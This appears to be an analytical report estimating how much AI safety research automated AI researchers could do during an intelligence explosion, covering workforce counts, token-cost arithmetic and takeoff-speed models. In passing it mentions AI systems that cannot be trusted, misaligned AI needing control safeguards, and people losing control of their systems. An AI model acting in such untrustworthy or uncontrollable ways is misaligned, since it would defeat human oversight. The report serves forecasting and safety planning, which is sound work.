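# How much AI safety research could be done during an intelligence explosion

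## What is being counted, and why

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research and so compress years of AI progress into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the term in the 1960s, when he wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. The process could end in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. AI safety research is work meant to keep advanced AI from acting against human interests. It includes alignment, which concerns what an AI is trying to do. AI systems that can do research could in principle do safety research too, and the question is how much they could do before superintelligence exists.

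In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism as a loop. A developer uses AI systems to do AI research, including writing code, running experiments and choosing which ideas to test. These systems find ways to make the next generation more capable or cheaper to run. The developer then uses that generation as a larger and better research staff, which finds the next improvement sooner. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved system back to work almost at once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. The loop could slow down because discoveries get harder to find, experiments use up computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. The evidence on whether the loop would overcome these obstacles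 is preliminary and mixed, though Chan and colleagues think on balance that it could.

The AI workforce in the loop could do safety research instead of capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more able or cheaper to run. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, observed in 2022 that people doing experimental alignment research spend most of their time much as other machine learning researchers do. An AI that can do capabilities research should therefore be able to do a good part of safety research too. Chan and colleagues cite some early evidence for this, a case in which AI systems working autonomously produced better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts did.

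### Why the amount matters

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the main reason for caring about this labor in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. Working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a great deal of difficult work, and an intelligence explosion would leave little time for it. Human researchers are few and slow. If AI labor drives capabilities research while safety research depends on people, safety falls further behind with each round of AI improvement. Carlsmith calls this a recipe for disaster unless the safety problem turns out to need only a little labor. The problem might be easy, AI progress might be slow enough for people to keep up, governments might sustain a global pause, or researchers might find a way to run emulated human brains on computers. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to rely on any of these possibilities.

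Carlsmith's essay centers on the "alignment MVP", a milestone Leike proposed in 2022. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike asked only for an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. Carlsmith's definition, which this report uses, sets a higher bar. It requires an AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

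The argument for aiming at an alignment MVP first is that it cannot be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, which would itself qualify as an alignment MVP. People who could build the superintelligence unaided could therefore also build the MVP, and would then have its help with the remaining work. People who could not build the superintelligence alone might still manage the MVP. The argument does not show that people can build either one. Leike also acknowledged that a system that can do alignment research is probably close in design to one that speeds up AI research in general, so developers may have automated capabilities research by the time an alignment MVP exists. He expected capabilities research to be automated whether or not anyone pursued the MVP.

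OpenAI adopted the plan in 2023. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that the company gave a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever four years to work out how to build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher of about human level, and then to use it to solve the rest of the problem.

Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons the effort could fail even if such a system exists. Either no amount of research at the level of top human experts would have been enough, or some amount would have been but developers did less than that, because they ran out of time or did not commit the computing power, staff and money. Estimates of the total amount of research are relevant to the second case. The amount could decide the outcome if alignment is too hard for a few hundred people to finish but can be solved with enough expert-level work. Outside that range the estimates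 matter little, though Carlsmith points out that even if expert-level work cannot solve alignment, automated research could still produce evidence of the danger, which would help the case for stopping.

### The sum

Estimates of the total vary in what they include, so it helps to fix one formula:

*total safety labor = safety share × number of automated researchers × speed × quality, summed over the window*

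An automated researcher is an AI system that can do the work of a human expert in AI research from start to finish. The number of automated researchers is how many copies run at the same time. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its inference compute (the computing power for running trained models) allows. Speed is how fast each copy thinks relative to a person. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, asks the reader to imagine someone who thinks 60 times faster than normal, so that a minute for other people is like an hour for them. Quality is the value of an hour of the AI's thinking relative to an hour of a skilled human researcher's. It equals 1 if the two are equally valuable, and is lower if the AI makes more mistakes or cannot be trusted, and higher if the AI has better ideas. The safety share is the fraction of a developer's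 research labor and computing power that goes to safety research.

The window is the time between the first automated researchers and superintelligence. All four factors may change during it, perhaps from month to month, so the formula multiplies them together for each month, divides each product by twelve, and adds up the results. The total is in researcher-years. A researcher-year is the amount of work a skilled human researcher does in a year, whether humans or AIs do it.

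*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a measure similar to this formula, called "AI research effort", which is the number of remote human researchers who would make an equal contribution. It depends on the number of AI researchers and the capability of each. The paper also points out that these factors compete for the same resources, which the formula doesn't show. A developer that doubles its inference compute can run twice as many AIs or give each one twice as much serial reasoning time. Gains from better training can likewise go into more copies or into fewer, smarter ones. An estimate that combines the highest plausible number with the highest plausible speed and quality therefore counts the same chips more than once. Quality may also have more room to grow than it seems. Human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education,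 yet MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields exceptional ones are hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

The formula measures labor, which is an input, and doubling the labor doesn't necessarily double the findings. One reason is that a count of researcher-years doesn't show how much of the work was done in sequence. A thousand people working for one year and one very long-lived person working for 1,000 years both provide 1,000 researcher-years. The thousand people can try 1,000 ideas in parallel, but they can't finish a line of thought that needs thirty successive steps of a month each, because they have only twelve months. The lone worker can build each project on the results of the last. Fast AIs fall between these two cases. A second unit, the serial year, captures the difference by counting a year's worth of thinking done in sequence by one worker.

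| Workforce, at human quality | Researcher-years | Serial years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 workers at human speed, for one year | 1,000 | 1 |
| 25 AIs at 40 times human speed, for one year | 1,000 | 40 |
| 1 worker at human speed, for 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Running more copies raises only the first count, while running them faster raises both, at least for thinking that doesn't require waiting for an experiment.

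### Where the window starts and ends

Under the strict definition, the window opens when an AI can do an expert's whole job, but automation arrives piece by piece. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be completing months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The window as defined here has therefore not opened, although AI already does some of the work, which an estimate with a looser starting point would count.

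Carlsmith offers two possible starting points, the alignment MVP and "hand-off", which is the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. An alignment MVP can exist well before hand-off, while people still check its work. One objection is that if people remain a required step, they set the pace, and a developer cannot turn large amounts of computing power into large amounts of research in a short time. Carlsmith replies that people could review the work as the AIs produce it and step in only when they find a problem. That would preserve the speed only if the AIs may build on results that nobody has checked yet, so an estimate that starts at the MVP and assumes the AIs work at full speed also assumes that they can be trusted to do this.

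The end of the window is no better defined than the start. Superintelligence might mean AIs with much deeper insight than any person, or, as Todd notes, AIs about as smart as people that pull ahead because they are fast and can copy themselves. Useful work could also stop earlier, if people lose control of their systems. Carlsmith thinks that before any such loss someone would probably have had AIs that could serve as alignment MVPs, because he expects an AI able to cause the loss to be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts. This is a reason to expect some window for useful work, but it doesn't establish whether that window would last two years or two weeks.

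When the workforce is growing, extending the window at its end adds far more researcher-years than extending it at its start. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if the trends of early 2025 continued until AI matched human research effort, the AI effort would go on growing at least 25-fold a year. Suppose it grows smoothly at that rate through a one-year window, with a constant share going to safety. The first three months then contain about 5% of the year's researcher-years, and the last three about 58%. Opening the window three months earlier adds about 2% to the total, while closing it three months later, with growth continuing, multiplies the total by about 2.3. But if the AIs run at a steady 40 times human speed, an extra three months at either end adds ten serial years. Delaying the end of the window therefore matters far more than starting early if safety research mostly needs volume,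 but the two matter equally if it needs long chains of dependent steps.

### The human baseline

AI systems would be joining an existing workforce of human researchers. Todd estimates that probably around 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, and probably under 10,000 work on frontier AI. (Control means safeguards that limit the damage if an AI turns out to be misaligned.) The figure of 1,000 also appears in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a version of the same book chapter, where a footnote cites a count from September 2025. That count found about 1,100 people, of whom about 600 were full-time technical researchers and about 500 did non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The figure of 600 is closer to what this report means by safety research.

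The count is a rough one. It adds up estimated staff at organizations known for safety work, so it misses academics who do similar research under another label. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed with 10 staff, thought 18 was closer. The count is also too high in places, at least for non-technical work. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25 staff, guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

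There is no good updated estimate for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field from last spring, lists a reliable headcount among the things its author could not find. It does report that between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, several times the size of the whole technical field in 2025. Many are junior, and nobody knows how many will stay in the field. MATS, one of the more prestigious programs, says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but other programs may well have lower rates. The true headcount at the end of 2026 could be far above 600.

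If the human field has 600 technical safety researchers, it produces 600 researcher-years of research per calendar year, but only one serial year. In the 2025 count, the fitted growth rate for technical staff is 21% a year, which implies that the field had done roughly 3,000 researcher-years of work in total by then. Chan and colleagues expect that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If the number were one million, assigning 0.06% of them to safety would match the entire human field.

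## How many automated researchers could run

The figure of millions of top researchers comes from a short calculation in the supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper. They divide the amount of text that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the amount an AI generates in doing a day's research, and get about 20 million researchers. Others who have made similar calculations get between 1 million and 100 million. The estimates differ mostly because people disagree about how much computing power a day of expert research takes, which nobody can measure until an AI can do an expert's whole job. In 2026, Anthropic actually had tens of thousands of AI agents working on its research and engineering.

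### The token method

Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A model writes one token at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, whether it belongs to an answer, a line of code or the model's private reasoning. Tokens can therefore measure both what a developer's chips can produce and what a piece of work uses up:

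*researcher-equivalents = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day*

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces around 10 trillion tokens a day. They base the number of tokens in a researcher-day on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which the evaluation group METR compared models with human experts. The models wrote 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million automated researchers. Chan and colleagues then allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so a researcher-day might take 50,000 to 5 million tokens, and the number of researchers ranges from 2 million to 200 million. The "at least millions" in their main text refers to the bottom of that range. The range reflects uncertainty only about the tokens in a researcher-day, because they hold OpenAI's output fixed and keep running costs at today's level.

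The token method estimates how many human researchers the AIs are equivalent to, not how many copies are running. An AI that gets through ten researcher-days of tokens in a day counts as ten researchers. The estimate is therefore the product of two terms in the previous section's formula, the number of automated researchers and their speed.

### How much text a developer can generate

The calculation follows *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) by the research organization Epoch AI, which estimated OpenAI's output in two ways, from its chips and from its customers' use.

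Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. About 44% of this, or 480,000 H100s, ran finished models, and the rest did training and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that chips serving a model reach 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, which leaves about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably used between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, at two operations per parameter. Each token would then take 100 billion to 600 billion operations, so the chips could generate roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

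Usage gives a simpler estimate. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. If these averaged 4,000 tokens, and outside software that calls OpenAI's models added another quarter, the total was about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined this with the other estimate to get a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in a month in mid-2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, so a figure of this size is at least plausible.

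These inputs are now more than a year old. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page in November 2026, spending on computing power was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. One year of growth at OpenAI's rate would turn 19 trillion tokens a day into nearly 60 trillion, if the cost of a token stayed the same. Chan and colleagues' figure of 10 trillion therefore looks low for late 2026, perhaps by a factor of several.

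But most of those tokens go to customers. A developer that wanted 20 million researchers would have to turn its customers away, and it would need chips for the researchers' experiments. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, roughly estimated that about a quarter of OpenAI's computing power served customers, half ran experiments and a quarter went to large training runs. He guessed that once AIs could do the research, a developer might use a fifth of its computing power to run them, three fifths for experiments and a fifth for training. Prices would rise until only the customers who gained most from AI, such as trading firms, could afford it.

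If the AI workforce got 20% of the chips, instead of the 44% that Epoch AI assigned to running models, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to about 9 million. This change is small compared with the tenfold error that Chan and colleagues allow for in each direction.

### How much text makes a day of research

Estimates of the tokens in a researcher-day differ by more than a hundredfold. Epoch AI first assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of 80 million people. Because a token of human thought may not be worth the same as a token from GPT-5, Epoch AI also looked at how many tokens GPT-5 used on a set of METR's software tasks. The model used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of work would then take 800,000 to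 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people.

Epoch AI combined these into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per workday, more than five times the figure Chan and colleagues use, which is why they get almost three times as many researchers as Epoch AI from about half as many tokens.

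Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed that a day's work takes far less text. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of Situational Awareness, he projected that the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s, the chip model before the H100, would be available in 2027 at about $1 an hour each. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought 33,000 tokens, so the chips could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, as he assumed, the chips would match nearly 200 million people thinking day and night. He halved this number to leave computing power for experiments. He called the speed of human thought a rough guess and said that the exact numbers mattered little beyond showing that the idea was plausible.

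At 100 tokens a minute, an eight-hour day comes to 48,000 tokens, about a tenth of Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000. This gap in tokens per day accounts for nearly all the difference between the two results. Half a trillion tokens an hour is 12 trillion a day, close to what Chan and colleagues assume for OpenAI. Dividing 12 trillion by 500,000 gives 24 million researchers instead of 100 million.

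Another approach divides a developer's computing power by what a human brain is thought to use, instead of counting tokens. Epoch AI points out that if a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's chips could have run only about 100,000 workers, around one seventieth of Epoch AI's own median estimate. The brain figure is very uncertain, and it is probably too high for work that models can already do. By Epoch AI's numbers, GPT-5 needed at most 6 × 10^17 operations for a programming task that takes a person an hour, while the brain would use 3.6 × 10^18 in that time. Nobody can make the same comparison for the parts of an expert's job that no model can do yet.

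All of the token estimates measure effort, not results. The 500,000 tokens in the RE-Bench figure are what models wrote in a run of up to eight hours, whether or not they did as well as an expert would in a day. A model that gave up early would use fewer tokens and so, by this arithmetic, would seem to be a more efficient researcher. Epoch AI avoids part of this problem by counting only work on tasks that AI can already do, and it stresses that there are many tasks AI cannot do however much computing power it uses. The number of tokens needed to match a given amount of human work also varies with the task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take. Research may also take more chip time per token than chat does, because a model working on a long task has to keep a long record in memory, which slows the chips down.

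### What an expert would cost to run

Chan and colleagues' assumption about running costs may matter more than any of this. Aschenbrenner argues for it using the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the best use of a training budget. Under these laws, the ideal size of a model grows with the square root of its training compute. Suppose a developer's effective training compute grows a hundredfold, tenfold from more chips and tenfold from better algorithms. The ideal model is then ten times larger, and each token should cost ten times as much. But if the better algorithms also make models ten times cheaper to run, the price of a token stays the same. Aschenbrenner noted that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than the much weaker GPT-3 did at its release.

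That argument is about the cost of each token, however, and an expert-level AI might need many more tokens for the same task. Models have improved since 2024 partly by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Greenblatt mentioned that one model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rose from about 75% to 85% when the cost per puzzle rose from $10 or less to more than $1,000. He thought the first AI able to do a research engineer's job might use $10 million to $20 million of computing power a year.

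*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how its research staff use AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a code editor), provides some evidence of actual costs. In mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 each. Average use was therefore at least $940 per person a day (a tenth of the staff at $7,000 or more, and another four tenths at $600 or more). The organization ran 3.1 agent-workdays (eight-hour blocks of agent running time) for each workday of human labor, so each agent-workday cost at least $300 at list prices.

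By comparison, 500,000 tokens at GPT-5's price of $10 per million cost $5. The token method counts only the cost of what the agents write, so the cost of what they read may explain part of the difference. Newer models may also cost more per token. But a gap of sixty times or more is larger than the error Chan and colleagues allow for.

The table below shows how much the estimate depends on the cost of a researcher-day. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing power. If a fifth of that went to AI workers, as in Greenblatt's guess, it would come to $8 billion a year. The table divides this amount by different values of that cost.

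| Cost of a researcher-day | Where the cost comes from | Researchers for $8 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Chan and colleagues' 500,000 tokens, at GPT-5's price | 4.4 million |
| $8 to $80 | Epoch AI's token counts for METR's software tasks, at the same price | 270,000 to 2.7 million |
| $300 | The least OpenAI can have used per agent-workday, at list prices | 73,000 |
| $27,000 to $55,000 | Greenblatt's $10 million to $20 million a year | 400 to 800 |

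List prices include a profit margin, so a developer would get more researchers for its money than the first three rows show. But the results differ by a factor of about ten thousand, far more than any plausible margin could explain.

The high costs might not last. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an automated researcher that cost $10 million a year at first would cost about $770,000 after one year and $59,000 after two. Greenblatt also expects any early shortage to be brief. Developers have usually found it easier to make a new ability cheap than to produce it, often through distillation, in which they train a small model on the output of a large one. The bottom row of the table is therefore most relevant to the start of the window, and it matters less if the window is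 long.

### Fewer, better and faster researchers

Greenblatt's own estimate of the workforce, which he called "trashy", is for a developer in about 2029 or 2030. He expected training runs of 10^28 to 10^29 operations by then, and calculated how many tokens the same computing power could generate. Converting the tokens into labor gave him 100 million human-equivalent workers, which already allows for AIs working day and night. He divided this by ten because the AIs might need extra inference compute to do the job at all, and by about another ten because matching the very best researchers would take still more. That leaves 1 million workers, each equivalent to Alec Radford, the researcher behind many of OpenAI's most important advances.

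The choice of unit explains much of the gap between this estimate and the others. Greenblatt suggested that OpenAI's research staff, which he expected to number 2,000 to 5,000, might be equivalent to 200 to 400 Radfords. If one Radford equals ten ordinary researchers, his million Radfords equal 10 million ordinary researchers, which is within a factor of two of Chan and colleagues' figure. Chan and colleagues also describe their researchers as "top" ones, but they don't adjust their figure for this.

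| Estimate | Chips | Tokens per eight-hour day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (2024) | Half of a projected 2027 fleet | 48,000 | 100 million, working day and night |
| Epoch AI (2025) | OpenAI's in 2025, for running models | 240,000 to 8 million | 7 million |
| Greenblatt (2025) | One developer's in about 2029 or 2030 | Not stated | 1 million top researchers |
| Chan and colleagues (2026) | OpenAI's, for running models | 500,000 | 20 million |

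Greenblatt then converted his million researchers into 20,000 AIs working at 50 times human speed, which would also do 1 million researcher-years of work in a calendar year. He got the factor of 50 by multiplying four guesses and rounding the result down from 60. The AIs produce tokens fast enough to work five times as fast as a person at any given moment, and working all hours adds another factor of three. They can pass easy subtasks to a weaker, faster AI without losing track of what they were doing, which might double their speed. They can also split a task among several copies that all start with the same knowledge of it, and Greenblatt allowed another factor of two for this better coordination.

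Greenblatt's AIs would do 15 to 30 serial years of thinking in a calendar year, rather than 50. Only the first two factors, which multiply to 15, describe a single AI thinking for longer and faster than a person. Passing subtasks to a weaker AI could raise that to 30 for work with enough easy steps. The last doubling comes from copies working in parallel, which finishes projects sooner but doesn't lengthen any one line of thought.

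The token method gives a similar speed. Greenblatt says that models usually write about 100 tokens a second. An AI writing at that rate all day would produce 8.6 million tokens, or 17 researcher-days by Chan and colleagues' measure. Their 20 million researchers would then be equivalent to about 1.2 million copies working at 17 times human speed, provided the copies never had to wait for a program or an experiment to finish.

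A developer can make each copy even faster by running fewer copies, but this reduces the total work they do. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated that a developer can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies and does a fifth as much work as they did together. Aschenbrenner used this estimate to convert his 100 million researchers at about five times human speed into about 1 million at about 100 times human speed.

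That seems to count the initial speed twice. His token arithmetic gives a total of 100 million human-equivalents, which is only 20 million copies at five times human speed. The trade would then leave 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, doing the work of 20 million people. His more dramatic scenario, with 100 million researchers each working at 100 times human speed, depends on large efficiency gains that the AIs would have to find after automation begins.

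### Agents at work in 2026

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects AI developers' reports on their own use of agents. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI reported that by November its research organization was using 5.7 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. The ratio had been 3.1 in mid-August, according to OpenAI's earlier report, and below 1 until June.

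OpenAI's ratio measures running time, so an agent that runs for eight hours adds one workday whatever it achieves, and an agent that runs continuously for a day adds three. A ratio of 5.7 therefore means fewer than two agents running continuously for each researcher. OpenAI counts managers and people who build research infrastructure as researchers.

Many of Anthropic's 30,000 agents may be idle. Pistillo and colleagues also quote Anthropic as saying that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that is true of the 30,000, only about 6,000 are working at any given moment, which adds up to 18,000 agent-workdays a day. Applying OpenAI's ratio to the 2,000 to 5,000 researchers that Greenblatt expected the company to have gives between 11,000 and 29,000 agent-workdays a day. The two companies may therefore be using similar amounts of agent labor, despite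 their very different headline figures.

An hour of this labor is not yet worth an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI found that when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the cases. Very little of the text the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Much of the agents' work is engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes from research. Working for long periods is less of a problem. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for at least 16 hours. The agents mainly lack the judgment to work that long without direction on a question whose answer nobody knows.

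The effect on Anthropic's output also suggests discounting the figure of 30,000. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to the company's August 2026 risk report, AI has made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. Frontier developers employ thousands of researchers, so the equivalent of 30,000 full researchers would have multiplied Anthropic's research staff several times. A speedup of less than two is hard to reconcile with such an increase, though a shortage of computing power for experiments could be masking part of the agents' contribution.

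Spending gives a rough idea of how many more such agents today's chips could support. At OpenAI's $300 per agent-workday, Anthropic's agents would cost about $2 billion a year if 6,000 were running at any moment, and about $10 billion if all 30,000 were. That is 5% to 25% of what Anthropic spends on computing power. If the company used all its chips for agents, it could therefore have four to twenty times as much agent labor as it had in August 2026, or several times more if its own costs are far below list prices. For the same chips to support millions of automated researchers, a day of expert research would have to cost much less than a day of an agent's work did that summer.

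## How long the window would last

A workforce of millions could do little safety research if it had only a few weeks before superintelligence arrived. The time available depends on takeoff speed, the rate at which AI capability rises during the window. Most estimates of takeoff speed use economists' model of how research leads to new technology. Better AI supplies more research labor, but each improvement takes more labor to find than the one before, and takeoff speed depends on which effect is stronger.

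Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in a paper for the research organization Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the developer can run twice as many AIs on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months if the pattern continued. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

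### The growth model

Chan and colleagues express the same idea in an equation:

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ*

A is the quality of AI software, which covers everything that makes AI better apart from more chips, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is the amount of research labor. At a given moment, doubling E multiplies dA/dt by 2^λ (lambda). If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas get to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that the same labor produces falls by a factor of 2^β. The equation leaves out computing power and data.

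While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, E depends on A. If AI becomes twice as cheap to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Chan and colleagues use the same relation for improvements that make each AI smarter instead of cheaper, though they describe this assumption as potentially questionable. Putting kA in place of E and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

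*(1/A) dA/dt = k^λ A^(λ−β)*

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If r is above 1, the growth rate of A rises as A rises, so each doubling of software takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, and if r is below 1, progress slows down. Researchers can estimate r before automation happens, because r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles.

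Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how often software improvements have recently been doubling the efficiency of AI training. Progress becomes ten times faster after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Rounded up to nine, these take

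*4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months*

At that point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. If it did, A would become infinite at about 19 months. Under this pattern, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the ninth takes about two weeks, so progress would look only moderately fast for most of the window.

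The figure of 17 months is sensitive to the value of λ. Chan and colleagues used 1.40, from estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of the two exponents, r, is still about right, but the length of the window also depends on the difference between them. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but extends the window from 17 months to about 32.

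The other choice in the calculation is to start at today's pace, which assumes that replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AIs would not by itself speed up the work. If the switch made progress eight times faster at the outset, the nine doublings would take about two months.

### What is known about r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is the source of the estimates. It compared the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models with growth in the number of research papers, a proxy for research effort. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include some values that imply explosive growth and others that imply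 growth would quickly fizzle out.

Counting language model papers is a poor measure of research effort because it misses work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that residual connections draw heavily on. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method based on OpenAI's staff and computing power after 2022. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year, computing power 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of language model software threefold. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight because it makes up about that share of research spending. Research inputs then grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96. This method also misses outside work, because it ignores the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Counting that research would probably raise r.

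A larger problem is that computing power grew throughout the period the data cover. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow far faster than the chips available for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labor accounts for only a third of research input, r should be a third of the original estimates, which puts every estimate below 1. In the case with r = 1.39, r falls to about 0.46, and each doubling takes 46% longer than the last. After 17 months, software would have improved about sixfold instead of 512-fold.

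Chan and colleagues discuss further reasons why r could be lower or higher than estimated. It could be lower because some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and much smaller ones when it doesn't. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to research may therefore have come from more chips. On the other hand, r could be higher because most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better tools. The estimates may also understate how much smarter AI would help, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

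Nobody has tested the equation at speeds close to those of an intelligence explosion. Economists built it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year. In the equation, infinite labor produces infinite progress immediately, but even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

### A forecast of the speed

Davidson and Tom Houlden used a version of this model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also for Forethought. They think an intelligence explosion driven by software would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and they give about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means the recent yearly amount from better software and more chips together.

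Their simulation starts when AI can do all AI research, holds computing power constant, and draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r, adjusted for limited computing power | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress possible before software reaches its limits, in years at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
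| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel labor doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden suppose that a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labor by 900. Five AI researchers who considered such a change expected total AI progress to become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. If all of the average speed-up came from software, software progress would be about 10 times faster. A simple economic model gave 15 times, because much of the extra labor is wasted when experiments are limited and many researchers work at once. Davidson and Houlden chose a central estimate of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

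The estimate of r started at 1.4, a figure for computer vision. It doubled to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, and improvements made after training raised it to 4. It then fell to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 to allow for software research getting harder by 2030. Several of these steps are guesses, and each changes r by more than the 0.2 that separates the final figure from the threshold.

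In the simulation, r also declines with every doubling, reaching zero when software hits its limits. To estimate how far away those limits are, Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first automated researcher might take 10^28 operations, and that a human brain performs perhaps 10^24 while growing up and learning. AI training could therefore become around 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, and it might improve further because human learning is far from perfect. Davidson and Houlden consider this input especially uncertain.

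| Progress compressed | Into a year or less | Into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

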